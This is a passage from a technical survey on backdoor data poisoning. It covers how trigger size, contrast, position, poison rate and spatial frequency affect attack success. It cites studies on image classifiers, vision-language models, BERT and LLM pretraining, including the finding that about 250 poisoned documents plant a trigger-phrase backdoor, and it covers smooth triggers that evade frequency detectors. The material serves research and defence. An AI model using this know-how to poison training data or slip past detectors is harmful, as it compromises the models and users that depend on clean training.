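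The networks had clearly learned the trigger, but the rule they had learned was closer to detecting a grey square in one exact position than to detecting a grey square anywhere. This shortcut is narrower than a person looking at the poisoned images would expect, so a low ASR on a changed trigger does not prove that the network failed to learn the original one.

Li and colleagues also changed the brightness of the grey pixels at test time, from the value of 128 out of 255 used in training. Darker pixels lowered the ASR sharply. Darkening reduces the contrast with the black pixels, and in the linear theory, too, a fainter test trigger has less effect on the score. Brighter pixels left the ASR at 100%, already the maximum.

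Because a trigger's effect can depend on its position, a defender who doesn't know the trigger may be able to disable it by moving the whole image. Li and colleagues mirrored each test image before classification, and the ASR of the *BadNets* attack fell from 100% to about 1% on two architectures, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Mirroring did not stop a clean-label attack, whose ASR stayed above 95%, probably because its trigger occupied all four corners, as in the improved version by Turner and colleagues, and looks the same when mirrored. Shrinking the images slightly and padding them at random positions reduced that attack's ASR to below 5%, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 to 4.3 points across the three attacks they tested.

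The weakness comes from the training data, not from triggers in general. When the poisoned images vary in position and scale during training, the network learns a more general rule, and Li and colleagues report that such an attack survives their defence. Variation during training can therefore make a trigger harder to learn but easier to activate. Wu and colleagues suspected that random crops delay the learning of a small patch, and the same crops would teach the network to recognise it in more places. Variation also matters for physical stickers, because the camera's angle and distance change every time.

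### Measuring how readily a model learns the trigger

The ASR describes the network at the end of training. To measure how readily a model picks up a trigger, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, introduced the poisoned examples gradually. They train a model with weights w on the clean data D and the poisoned data P by minimising

L(D, w) + β·L(P, w) + λ·Ω(w),

where L is the loss, Ω is a penalty on large weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number β runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the model ignores the poisoned examples, and at 1 it gives them their full weight. For each β they measure the loss on test images that carry the trigger and should, from the attacker's point of view, get the attacker's label. The loss plotted against β is the backdoor learning curve. If it drops steeply near β = 0, a small amount of attention to the poisoned examples is enough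 to plant the backdoor.

They summarise the curve by its slope at β = 0, which they can calculate without training on the poisoned data. At the best weights for a given β, the gradient of the whole expression is zero. If β rises slightly, the weights must shift to keep it at zero, and this determines how far they move. The slope is then

dL/dβ = −gᵀ H⁻¹ h,

where g is the gradient of the loss on the triggered test images, h is the gradient on the poisoned training images, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how strongly the clean data and the penalty resist a change in the weights.

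For a linear classifier, the formula shows why the trigger's properties matter. The trigger adds a vector of length α to every poisoned training image and every triggered test image, so it contributes α to each gradient and α² to their product. Trigger strength has the same double effect in the single gradient step. A stronger penalty makes H larger and the slope smaller.

Cinà and colleagues then convert the slope to a score between −1 and 1,

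θ = −(2/π)·arctan(dL/dβ),

with high values for models that learn the backdoor readily. A slope of −1 gives a score of 0.5, a slope of −10 gives 0.94 and a slope of −100 gives 0.994.

"Speed" here means the drop in loss per unit of weight on the poisoned examples. Wu and colleagues instead measured the number of training steps when they found that networks fit most kinds of poisoned images sooner than clean ones. A model could need very little poisoned weight and still take many steps to train.

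Most of the experiments used simple models, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, on pairs of classes with 1,500 training images. For the photographs, these models worked on features from a pretrained AlexNet. Cinà and colleagues changed one property at a time:

- **Size.** Doubling the side of the patch, from 3 to 6 pixels on MNIST and from 8 to 16 on CIFAR-10, made the loss fall faster, especially in the more flexible models.
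- **Visibility.** A pattern spread over the whole picture had the same effect when they raised its maximum intensity from 10, which is almost imperceptible, to 75.
- **Poison share.** Curves became steeper as the share rose from 1% to 10% and 20%.
- **Model complexity.** A weaker penalty on large weights, or a kernel that allows a more sharply curved boundary, also made the curves steeper.

The size result agrees with that of Abad and colleagues. Both studies train a simple classifier on fixed features, except on MNIST, where Cinà and colleagues trained their classifiers directly on the pixels. The patches are very different, however, and one that is 16 pixels on a side covers a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image.

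The link with complexity is the strongest evidence on the shortcut explanation. The weights of linear classifiers grew as they learned the backdoor, so even a simple trigger made the classifier more complex. In some heavily penalised models, the penalty kept the weights too small for this, and the models learned the task but not the trigger, with high clean accuracy and a low ASR. This happened in fewer settings when the trigger was larger or more visible. The bit-counting argument predicts the same trade-off.

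### Where the learning curve misses the outcome

The formula is unstable for deep networks, so Cinà and colleagues trained at a small value of β and divided the change in loss by β. They fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks on ten classes of photographs.

| Network | Epochs | Poison rate | Score θ at β = 0.01 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 5% | 0.9955 | 41.6% |
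| ResNet-18 | 50 | 5% | 0.9986 | 52.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 5% | 0.9965 | 72.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 15% | 0.9955 | 88.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 15% | 0.9966 | 94.4% |

The scores look almost identical because the arctangent maps large slopes to nearly equal values. Inverting the arctangent shows that for ResNet-18 with 5% poisoned data, a β of 0.01 reduced the loss by about 1.4 after 10 epochs and 4.5 after 50. Longer training therefore made the network about three times as responsive to the trigger.

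Tripling the poison rate from 5% to 15% did not change the score of ResNet-18 after 10 epochs, although the ASR more than doubled. The initial slope thus does not reflect one of the factors that determine the outcome in a deep network. Scores calculated at larger values of β rise with the poison rate, but only slightly.

Cinà and colleagues reached an ASR of only 41.6% at a poison rate of 5%, whereas 75 poisoned images, or 0.15%, were enough for Turner and colleagues. One reason may be that Cinà and colleagues gave each class its own wrong label instead of using a single target label. The network therefore had to learn several links between trigger and label, each from a fraction of the poisoned images.

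ResNet-50 is the larger network and learned the backdoor better. Abad and colleagues also found larger models more vulnerable, with VGG the most vulnerable, but Pang and colleagues ranked VGG as the least vulnerable of three architectures and ResNet as the most. Pang and colleagues suggest that ResNet's connections that skip layers help a trigger's signal travel through the network. This matters when the whole network trains on the trigger, but when most layers are frozen, the size of the layer that reads the features may matter more. Abad and colleagues attribute the result for VGG to its large number of neurons, but AlexNet, which has nearly the same fully connected layers, resisted the attack. They suspect that AlexNet resisted because of its dropout, which randomly switches off units in training, but leave the question open.

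### Poison rate: a share or a number

Raising the poison rate usually raises the attack success rate, but it also lowers clean accuracy somewhat. In the experiments of Abad and colleagues, clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in nearly every case. The exception was ResNet on TinyImageNet, where it fell from 84.0% to 81.9% with 2% of the training set poisoned.

The same poison rate can have different effects depending on how it is implemented. Pang and colleagues compared three ways of setting a 1% poison rate. When they mixed triggered images into the dataset once, as an outside attacker would, the *BadNets* attack had an ASR of 59.3%. When they put a fixed number of triggered images into every batch, the small group of images used for each weight update, the ASR rose to 72.4%. When they instead multiplied the loss on triggered images by 0.01, it was only 21.6%. This last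 method resembles the β of the learning curves, which is another reason for caution in using the curves to predict the results of a real attack.

These experiments used datasets of a fixed size, so the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data rose together, and the results can't show which of the two determines whether an attack succeeds. Souly and colleagues separated them for language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Larger models got more data, as is usual in practice. In the poisoned documents, random text followed a short trigger phrase, so that a backdoored model would produce gibberish after the phrase but continue ordinary text normally.

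About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so they would have needed about 5,000 poisoned documents if success had depended on the share of poisoned data. For the largest model, 250 documents were about 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues also found that, in fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their proportion.

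A marker phrase differs from an image patch in ways that favour this result. The phrase is either present or absent, which corresponds to full contrast in the image experiments, and it looks the same in every document. Almost no clean text contains it, so more clean data adds almost no counterexamples. Under these conditions, the bit-counting argument predicts that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant. A faint patch might well behave differently, because its effect overlaps with the ordinary variation of clean images. The number also stayed roughly constant in Li and Liu's small MNIST experiment, but only over a range of 4,000 to 10,000 images.

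Producing gibberish is a simple, easily recognised behaviour, and the pretraining experiments do not show that a more complicated one would need equally few documents. Souly and colleagues also did not train models with more than 13 billion parameters, so the language result may not extend to larger ones.

### The evidence for each property

In the table, speed means the drop in loss per unit of weight on the poisoned examples, unless it mentions epochs.

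| Property | Effect on attack success | Effect on speed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Large for small patches on frozen features, slight for most attacks when all layers train | Larger triggers are faster | Good for the direction; the reversal in *BadFusion* comes from one system |
| Contrast | Large, with a steep fall once the patch is mostly transparent | More visible triggers are faster | Good, from two studies with different methods |
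| Colour | Depends on the pixels that the patch covers | Not measured | Good for MNIST, weaker for photographs |
| Shape | Scattered pixels can beat a square | Not measured | Weak, from one comparison |
| Position in training | Depends on the dataset and fades for larger patches, except on TinyImageNet | Not measured | Good that it varies, weak on the reason |
| Position at test time | A shift of two or three pixels can halve the ASR | Does not apply | Good for triggers that stay in one place during training |
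| Poison rate | Higher rates help, mostly when the trigger is weak | Faster in simple models, and fewer epochs in the MNIST test of Li and Liu | Strong |
| Number of poisoned examples | About 250 documents suffice across language models of very different sizes | Not compared here | Good for one simple behaviour, limited for images |

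## Spatial frequencies in image triggers

Pang and colleagues' *BadNets* attack worked better with nine scattered pixels than with nine pixels in a square, possibly because a lone pixel differs sharply from its neighbours. Spatial frequency, which is how quickly pixel values change across an image, makes such differences measurable. A clear sky contains mostly low spatial frequencies, while fur and the edges of a sticker contain high ones. (Mapping frequency is a property of the network's output, not of the image.)

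### The cosine transform on an 8-by-8 block

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites a block of pixels as a sum of fixed wave patterns. A block of 8 by 8 pixels has 64 patterns, numbered (j, k) with j and k from 0 to 7. Pattern (0, 0) is uniform, (0, 1) goes once from light to dark across the block, and (7, 7) switches at every pixel in both directions. The amount of each pattern in the block is its coefficient,

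D(j, k) = c(j)·c(k)·Σ x(m, n)·cos(π(2m + 1)j/16)·cos(π(2n + 1)k/16),

where x(m, n) is the brightness of the pixel in row m and column n, and the sum runs over all 64 pixels. The factor c is √(1/8) for index 0 and 1/2 for the others. With this scaling, the squares of the coefficients add up to the same total as the squares of the pixel values. That total is the block's energy, and the coefficients show how it divides among the patterns. The transform is also linear, so adding a trigger to an image adds the trigger's coefficients to the image's.

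A block of sky might brighten steadily from 100 at its left edge to 128 at its right. Excluding the average brightness, 98.8% of its energy is in the single pattern (0, 1), and only 0.1% (about 5.5 units out of 5,376) is in patterns with an index of 4 or more.

A 3-by-3 patch might raise the nine pixels in one corner of the block by 100. The added square has an energy of 9 × 100², or 90,000, and about 13,300 of this is in patterns with an index of 4 or more. This multiplies the block's high-frequency energy by more than 2,000. The increase comes from the patch's sharp edges, because a sum of slow waves cannot jump by 100 from one pixel to the next.

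Even so, about 85% of the patch's energy is in the lower patterns. The patch stands out at high frequencies because the clean block has almost no energy there. Photographs in general also have little high-frequency energy, as their average power falls roughly as the inverse square of the frequency. A detector can therefore find a trigger by its unusual amount of high-frequency energy, but it doesn't follow that a network recognises the trigger by its high frequencies.

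### Existing triggers and a detector for them

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, compared the average DCT spectra of clean and triggered images from CIFAR-10 and PubFig, a set of face photographs. All eight triggers they tested left strong high-frequency artefacts. The triggers included white squares, watermarks, a blended cartoon, nearly invisible noise and facial features produced by a generative network.

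The high frequencies have different causes in different triggers. A small patch has sharp edges, and the nearly invisible noise is itself a high-frequency pattern. Generative networks leave artefacts when they enlarge a small internal image to full size. Zeng and colleagues attribute the blended trigger's high frequencies to the mixing of two unrelated images, which makes neighbouring pixels differ more. That explanation is incomplete, because the transform is linear and mixing two images cannot create high frequencies that neither contains. The hard outlines of the cartoon are a likelier source.

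They then trained a detector on the DCT coefficients of images without showing it any of the real triggers. They left half the training images clean and altered the other half in generic ways, by adding a white or coloured block, random noise, a shadow or a faint copy of another image. For the test, they applied the real triggers to half of a separate set of images. The detector caught an average of 98.5% of the triggered images across 20 combinations of trigger and dataset (CIFAR-10, PubFig and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs). The lowest rate was 90.5%, for the *BadNets* white square on CIFAR-10. A detector trained on raw pixels caught 1.4% of the images with that trigger.

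The 98.5% figure leaves out false alarms, but their rate can be calculated from the accuracies that Zeng and colleagues also report. The detector flagged about 2.3% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and about 12% on GTSRB. In the running example, with 500 patched images among 50,000, it would catch about 450 of them and also discard about 1,100 clean images. When they applied a detector trained on CIFAR-10 to GTSRB, it flagged about 63% of clean images. Retraining it briefly on 100 clean traffic signs and altered copies of them raised its accuracy from about 68% to about 91% for most triggers, but it then missed more than half of the images with the blended cartoon. How much high-frequency energy is unusual therefore depends on the dataset.

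### A smooth trigger

Zeng and colleagues also built a trigger without the artefacts. Using a network trained on clean data, they repeatedly computed small image changes that pushed its predictions towards one label. They passed each change through a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, and added the filtered change to the trigger. The final trigger is a faint, blurry pattern over the whole image.

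With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the smooth trigger reached an ASR of about 95% within one epoch, when the network's accuracy on the training data was still below 30%. The final ASR was 97.25%, and clean accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 85.5% for a clean network. Zeng and colleagues infer that the trigger contains features that networks learn easily.

Smoothness alone doesn't explain this result. Blurred versions of random patches and natural images, used as triggers, had an average ASR of only 75.5%, took longer to train, and reduced clean accuracy to 76.3%. The optimised trigger had an advantage because its changes already moved a clean network towards the target label. A fair test of low frequencies would need an equally strong trigger, optimised in the same way, in another frequency band.

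The smooth trigger was harder to detect, but still detectable. Retraining the detector on blurred patches helped only against the same patches. After one epoch of retraining on images with the smooth trigger, the detector classified 82.5% of images correctly in a test with that trigger, and it caught 89.4% of images with blurred triggers that were not in its training data. Rejecting the flagged images at test time cut the ASR to 19.7%. This retraining required an example of an optimised smooth trigger, which the first detector had not needed.

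### Training a separate network for each band

Testing whether networks learn triggers in some bands more easily requires training a new network for each band. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) did this with triggers that change a single DCT coefficient in blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, only in the two colour channels that people see less well than brightness. The experiments poisoned 5% of the training set and kept the size of the change the same for each position. The table gives the ASR for some of the positions, from low to high frequency.

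| Changed coefficient | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 6) | 84.2% | 81.5% |
| (4, 4) | 70.9% | 44.7% |
| (8, 8) | 13.7% | 77.1% |
| (12, 12) | 90.4% | 96.7% |
| (20, 20) | 99.7% | 95.2% |
| (28, 28) | 99.9% | 98.7% |

Triggers at every tested position from (12, 12) upwards had an ASR above 90% on both datasets, while those at lower positions had an ASR below 85%. Low-frequency triggers also reduced clean accuracy more. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.6% with the trigger at (4, 4) and 87.0% with the trigger at (28, 28).

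The theory of Flynn and colleagues, in which the best trigger lies along a direction where clean images vary little, predicts this advantage for higher frequencies. If power falls with the square of the frequency, the typical size of a coefficient is inversely proportional to the frequency. A coefficient at (28, 28) would then be about a seventh the size of one at (4, 4), so the same added amount would be about seven times as large relative to the ordinary variation. High-frequency triggers may be easier to learn because clean images contain little that resembles them, and not because networks prefer high frequencies.

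This explanation doesn't account for every result in the table. On CIFAR-10, the trigger at (8, 8) nearly failed, while the one at (2, 6) did well despite its lower frequency. On GTSRB, the weakest position was (4, 4). Each figure may come from a single training run, so some of the unevenness could be chance.

The difference between bands was larger in a clean-label version of the attack. For this version, Wang, Yao and colleagues strengthened the trigger and first altered the poisoned images adversarially, as Turner and colleagues had. On CIFAR-10, the high-frequency trigger at (31, 31) reached an ASR of 94.9%, while the middle-frequency one at (15, 15) reached 53.3%. Both had reached 99.9% with false labels. Strong, plentiful dirty-label poisoning may therefore hide differences between bands that appear when the trigger is harder to learn.

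High-frequency triggers are also easier to erase. The researchers' standard trigger uses both (15, 15) and (31, 31). When they smoothed the training images with the smallest Gaussian filter they tried, its ASR fell from nearly 100% to 26% on CIFAR-10 and 8% on GTSRB. Clean accuracy fell too, by 17 and 6 points, because ordinary classification also depends on fine detail.

### Choosing bands by sensitivity or by content

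Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door!*, used a clean network to choose the trigger's frequencies. They added one wave pattern at a time to test images, always at the same strength, and recorded how many errors the network made with each pattern. They then put the trigger in the frequencies that caused the most errors and trained a new network on the poisoned data.

To check whether this choice mattered, they also tried random frequencies and the least sensitive ones, using a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They measured the size of the change by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale in decibels on which a higher number means a smaller change. For colour values from 0 to 255, a PSNR of 47 dB corresponds to a typical change of about 1.1 per value, and 31 dB to about 7.

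| Frequencies that carry the trigger | PSNR | ASR, 1% poisoned | ASR, 2% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | about 47 dB | 87.7% | 98.0% |
| Random, first set | 47.6 dB | 53.9% | 60.5% |
| Random, second set | 46.6 dB | 56.9% | 66.1% |
| Least sensitive, small change | 51.2 dB | 22.6% | 56.0% |
| Least sensitive, large change | 31.2 dB | 0.3% | 92.8% |

The fairest comparison is between sensitive and random frequencies, because the changes are about equally large. The sensitive ones did much better at both poison rates. The least sensitive frequencies reached 92.8% only at the higher poison rate and with a change several times larger.

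Hammoud and Ghanem argue that the network relies on its most sensitive frequencies for classification, and so learns a trigger there easily. Their measurements fit the account based on variation equally well, because a network can be most sensitive to the waves that vary least among clean images. They mention that the random and least sensitive sets included low frequencies, which is consistent with this account. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a frequency that varies little among clean images and to which the network is insensitive, but they didn't test such cases separately.

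*WPDA* (2024) uses the opposite criterion. Song, Li and colleagues split images with wavelets, which separate frequencies as the DCT does but also record where in the image they occur. Within each group of frequency regions, they chose the region with the largest average coefficient over the training set, excluding the very lowest frequencies. They reasoned that these regions contain information rather than noise. But positive and negative coefficients cancel in the average, so it is a poor measure of how much the images vary in a region.

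With only two poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues' attack had an ASR of 98.1% on a variant of ResNet-18 and 77.5% on a VGG network. None of the seven other attacks they tried exceeded 13% with two images. These results are little evidence about the effect of frequency bands, because the trigger was also strong. In training, they replaced the original content of the chosen regions with the trigger, and at test time they made the trigger a third stronger than in training. They didn't compare different regions at equal strength.

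Their results for the other attacks do show that low-frequency triggers vary widely in effectiveness. With 0.1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, one low-frequency attack had an ASR of 12.7% on the ResNet, while another, which uses the lowest wavelet frequencies, reached 86.2%. Whether a trigger works evidently depends on much more than its use of low frequencies.

### Frequency shortcuts without an attacker

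Ordinary classes can also have distinctive frequencies. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, built four artificial datasets, each with four classes. In each dataset, the images of one class contained frequencies from a single band, ranging from the lowest band in the first dataset to the highest in the last. A ResNet-18 learned this class first in all four datasets, even when it used the highest band, which suggests that networks do not always learn low frequencies first.

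The single-band class was also the visually simplest, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the band. It does show that a high-frequency class can be easy to learn if its frequencies distinguish it from the other classes. In a set of ten ImageNet classes, the two that the network learned fastest also had unusual spectra. Zebra images have far more energy than other classes in the middle and high frequencies, and hummingbird images have less across almost the whole spectrum.

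Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues ranked frequencies by how much a trained network's loss rose when each was removed, then kept only the top 5% in each image. Networks could still recognise container ships and Siamese cats. When the researchers kept only those same frequencies in images of other classes, predictions shifted towards "container ship" or "Siamese cat". The frequencies thus behave somewhat like a backdoor trigger, although no attacker inserted them. They corresponded to textures in some classes and shapes in others, and neither larger networks nor common forms of data augmentation fully prevented the shortcuts.

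Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, extended the search to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their method samples many combinations of frequencies, keeps those that give the lowest loss for a class, and searches within them in finer steps. They report that both convolutional networks and transformers learn frequency shortcuts. These shortcuts can help on new test sets that preserve texture but hurt on sketches and other renditions, where texture is missing.

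Repeated searches on CIFAR-10 sometimes found different frequencies for the airplane class, although the filtered images all showed similar stripes. A frequency shortcut therefore need not be a fixed set of frequencies. The 2025 method counts a class as having a shortcut if a small set of frequencies is enough to recognise its images. The stricter 2023 test also requires that the same frequencies pull other images towards that class, so only the 2023 test resembles a test for a backdoor.

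### Changing the band after training

The results in *FreqDoor* (2026) appear to clearly favour low frequencies. Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan attacked models that take an image and answer in text. A Fourier transform, which is closely related to the DCT, splits an image into amplitudes (how strong each wave is) and phases (where its peaks fall). Their trigger mixes some of a second image's amplitudes into the first and leaves the phases unchanged, which preserves most of the visible structure. They trained only the small component that connects the model's image and text parts, with 40% of the training examples poisoned.

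They then took the trained models and restricted the trigger to one frequency band at a time. The image-quality figures were the same for all three models. SSIM measures structural similarity and equals 1 for identical images.

| Band | InstructBLIP | LLaVA | BLIP-2 | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.4% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 29.2 dB | 0.957 |
| Middle | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 45.6 dB | 0.995 |
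| High | 3.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 47.7 dB | 0.997 |

Prodhan and colleagues kept each model fixed and changed the trigger only at test time. Their figures therefore measure which part of a learned trigger activates the backdoor, not which trigger a model would learn most easily. The two can differ, as they did when Li and colleagues shifted a learned patch by a few pixels. A model trained on a high-frequency trigger from the start might respond to it reliably.

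The triggers in the three bands also differ in strength. The low-frequency trigger changes a typical colour value by about 9 out of 255, the middle one by 1.3 and the high one by 1.1. This is because the attack replaces a fixed percentage of each amplitude, and photographs have small amplitudes at high frequencies. In a separate test, Prodhan and colleagues varied the percentage within a fixed band. On InstructBLIP, the ASR was 31.6% when the second image contributed 5% of the amplitude and 94.0% when it contributed 25%. Even the 5% trigger had a PSNR of 33 dB, so it changed the image far more than the middle- and high-frequency triggers in the table. Those triggers might have failed because they were faint, regardless of their frequency.

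### Which band predictions carry over

Zeng and colleagues found that triggers with sharp edges or fine noise left high-frequency artefacts on every dataset they examined. The artefacts stand out because photographs have little energy at high frequencies. Detecting triggers by these artefacts fails when the triggers are designed to be smooth.

The best-supported prediction is that a trigger of a given magnitude is easier to learn at frequencies where clean images vary little. This accounts for most of Wang, Yao and colleagues' results on two datasets and is consistent with Hammoud and Ghanem's on a third. When an attack instead changes each frequency by a fixed percentage, most of the trigger is in the low frequencies, as in *FreqDoor*. Much of the apparent disagreement about which frequency band is best comes from the difference between these two ways of setting the trigger's strength.

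No study supports a general rule that networks learn low-frequency or high-frequency triggers first. The exact ranking of the bands depends on the dataset. For example, the trigger at (8, 8) had an ASR of 13.7% on CIFAR-10 and 77.1% on GTSRB. The ranking also depends on the other classes, since a zebra's stripes are a useful cue only if few other classes have them. A trigger in the same band would have to compete with the stripes. Preprocessing matters too. Hammoud and Ghanem's backdoor stopped working when they compressed the test images, unless they had also compressed images during training.

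## Spectral bias and the smoothness of the backdoor function

Networks may also learn triggers early because the function they have to learn is smooth. This explanation rests on spectral bias, also called the frequency principle, the finding that networks fit the low mapping frequencies of a target function before the high ones. Mapping frequency describes the network's output and is easy to confuse with the spatial frequencies of an image. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) calls the first response frequency and the second image frequency.

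A smooth function can detect a sharp-edged patch, even though the patch has high spatial frequencies. For example, a detector can add up the brightness of the patch's nine pixels and subtract the brightness of the pixels around them. Its output rises at a constant rate as the patch fades in. Conversely, images with no spatial variation can require a function that isn't smooth. If every image is a uniform grey with a brightness from 0 to 255, and the label depends on whether this number is even or odd, the output has to flip 255 times between black and white. Spectral bias therefore doesn't predict whether sharp or blurred triggers are easier to learn.

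### Fitting a sum of sine waves

The clearest demonstration uses a curve instead of images. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) added ten sine waves with 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between 0 and 1. They trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce the sum from 200 equally spaced points and tracked how much of each wave its output contained. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest and so contributed more to the loss. Xu and colleagues saw the same order with sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x) and a different activation function.

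Nobody can compute a full Fourier transform over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, so Xu and colleagues used a filter. For each training example *i*, they replaced the label *y* with a weighted average of all the labels, in which nearby examples count for more:

y_low(i) = Σⱼ G(i, j)·y(j) / Σⱼ G(i, j), with G(i, j) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2δ).

The remainder, y_high = y − y_low, is the high-frequency part, and δ sets how far the average reaches. When an example's neighbours all share its label, the average equals the label and y_high is zero. They filtered the network's outputs in the same way and compared each part with the same part of the labels. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, with three architectures, the error in the low-frequency part fell much faster than the error in the high-frequency part. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) also found spectral bias in modern classifiers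 trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Why gradient descent starts with the slow components

Rahaman and colleagues derive the order from the shape of ReLU networks, which are made of flat pieces joined at creases. If you write such a function as a sum of waves, the component at frequency *k* shrinks at least as fast as 1/k^(Δ+1). The number Δ lies between 1 and the number of input dimensions, depending on the direction of the wave. A small change in the weights can alter that component by an amount of order 1/k^Δ at most. Since a gradient step changes the weights once for all frequencies, the remaining error *h* at frequency *k* obeys

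|dh(k)/dt| = O(k^(−Δ)).

For a curve with a single input, Δ is 1. If the bound were exact, the error at 50 cycles would shrink a tenth as fast as the error at 5 cycles. The bound is only an upper limit on this rate, so it explains why a network cannot learn high frequencies quickly but does not prove that it always learns low frequencies first.

A network's function can only be steep if its weights are large, and gradient descent enlarges them gradually. Rahaman and colleagues found that the weights grew as the network fitted higher frequencies. Xu and colleagues prove that, in a network with one hidden layer and small weights, the lower of two frequencies produces the larger gradient for every weight, except in a tiny share of possible weight settings. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends the analysis to deeper networks.

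Spectral bias depends on a function's frequency across the whole input space. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network to fit a signal that changed quickly along a closed, flower-shaped curve. The signal was easier to learn when the flower had more petals, because the petals spread neighbouring points apart in the plane, which let a smoother function of the plane fit them.

A trigger has a similar effect on false labels. Without a patch, a frog labelled "airplane" lies among frogs with correct labels, and a function that fits it has to rise and fall again within a small region. Such a spike has a high mapping frequency, and the 450 or so falsely labelled images in the running example would need many of them. The patch moves all these images in the same direction, by a distance equal to the trigger strength α, and a single step in that direction fits them all. Spectral bias thus suggests why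 a network should learn the trigger before it memorises the images. It also implies that a weaker trigger is harder to learn, because the step has to be steeper.

### The two mappings in a poisoned BERT

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, tried to measure a backdoor's frequency directly. They poisoned SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, using either a few rare words or a fixed sentence as the trigger. They then fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on the poisoned data.

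They evaluated the same network on two groups of texts and treated its behaviour on each group as a separate function. The clean mapping takes ordinary texts to their true labels, and the backdoor mapping takes triggered texts to the target label. They applied Xu and colleagues' filter to both mappings, with δ set to 4. They measured the distance between two texts as the distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts words.

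Their first measurement was the share of the output in each part:

low-frequency ratio = ‖y_low‖ / ‖y‖, high-frequency ratio = ‖y_high‖ / ‖y‖.

The low-frequency ratio was much larger than the high-frequency ratio for both mappings. The backdoor mapping's low-frequency ratio stayed near 1 throughout training. Its high-frequency ratio was typically about a hundredth of the clean mapping's, which rose as training went on.

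The second measurement was the relative error, the difference between the network's output and the labels within one frequency part, divided by the size of the labels there. Low-frequency errors fell faster than high-frequency ones. The backdoor's low-frequency error fluctuated at first and then dropped quickly to a small value, while the clean mapping's declined gradually. Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the backdoor converges sooner because its mapping has a lower frequency.

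### A single label has no high frequencies

The filter compares each text's label with those of its neighbours, and every triggered text has the same label. If the filter averages only over triggered texts, as the split suggests, the average always equals the label, so the high-frequency part of the target is zero for any trigger, any texts and any δ. The relative error in the high-frequency part is then undefined, because it divides by zero.

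The network's outputs behave in much the same way once the attack works. In a small example, four triggered texts and four clean texts each get a score, which is positive when the network predicts the target label. Each text's score is averaged with the scores of the three others in its group, with a weight of 1 on its own score and 0.1 on each of the others.

| | Triggered texts | Clean texts |
|---|---|---|
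| Scores | 5.0, 5.1, 4.9, 5.0 | 5, −5, 5, −5 |
| Low-frequency ratio | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| High-frequency ratio | 0.004 | 0.31 |

These invented numbers reproduce the pattern that Wu, Zhang and colleagues report, including a high-frequency ratio about 70 times smaller for the backdoor. The example does not depend on what the trigger is. The clean ratio would also rise during training, because an untrained classifier gives all texts similar scores and only later separates them.

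The measure also does not distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. If someone relabelled a few hundred random texts as positive without adding a trigger, their labels would also be constant, and the high-frequency part of the target would again be zero. Yet the network could fit those texts only by memorising them, which should be slow. The backdoor does converge quickly, but the ratios do not explain why.

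The network also has to learn more than a constant function. It must give the target label to a text with the trigger and the true label to the same text without it, and neither mapping alone contains this switch. For images, the steepness of the switch is easy to estimate. A patch that changes 27 colour values by 0.5 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves an image by 0.5 × √27, or about 2.6. Two unrelated photographs whose values typically differ by 0.3 are about 0.3 × √3,072 apart, or 16.6. The output must therefore change within about a sixth of the distance between unrelated photographs.

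This estimate does not prove that the backdoor is the steeper function. Turner and colleagues changed a clean network's predictions with small adversarial perturbations, so the ordinary classifier is also steep in some directions. But the estimate fits the unusually slow learning of the small *BadNets* patch in *BackdoorBench*.

### A defence built on the frequency account

An intervention could provide support for the explanation that the measurements cannot. Wu, Zhang and colleagues designed a defence, MuScleLoRA, that combines three changes to training intended to make the clean task easier relative to the backdoor.

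The first is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models efficiently. It freezes the original weights W₀ of a layer and trains only a small correction, the product of two narrow matrices R and L. The model then has less spare capacity for a backdoor.

The second change, which comes from the frequency account, multiplies the numbers between the two matrices by fixed scaling factors S:

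h = W₀x + R(Lx ⊙ S),

where ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. For BERT the factors ran from 1 to 28. To see why scaling might help, take sin(12x), which changes quickly with *x*. If the network receives z = 12x instead, it only has to learn sin(z), which changes a twelfth as fast. Since the clean mapping is supposed to have more high frequencies, it should gain more from the scaling than the backdoor does. Numerical methods that use networks to fit rapidly varying functions rely on the same idea.

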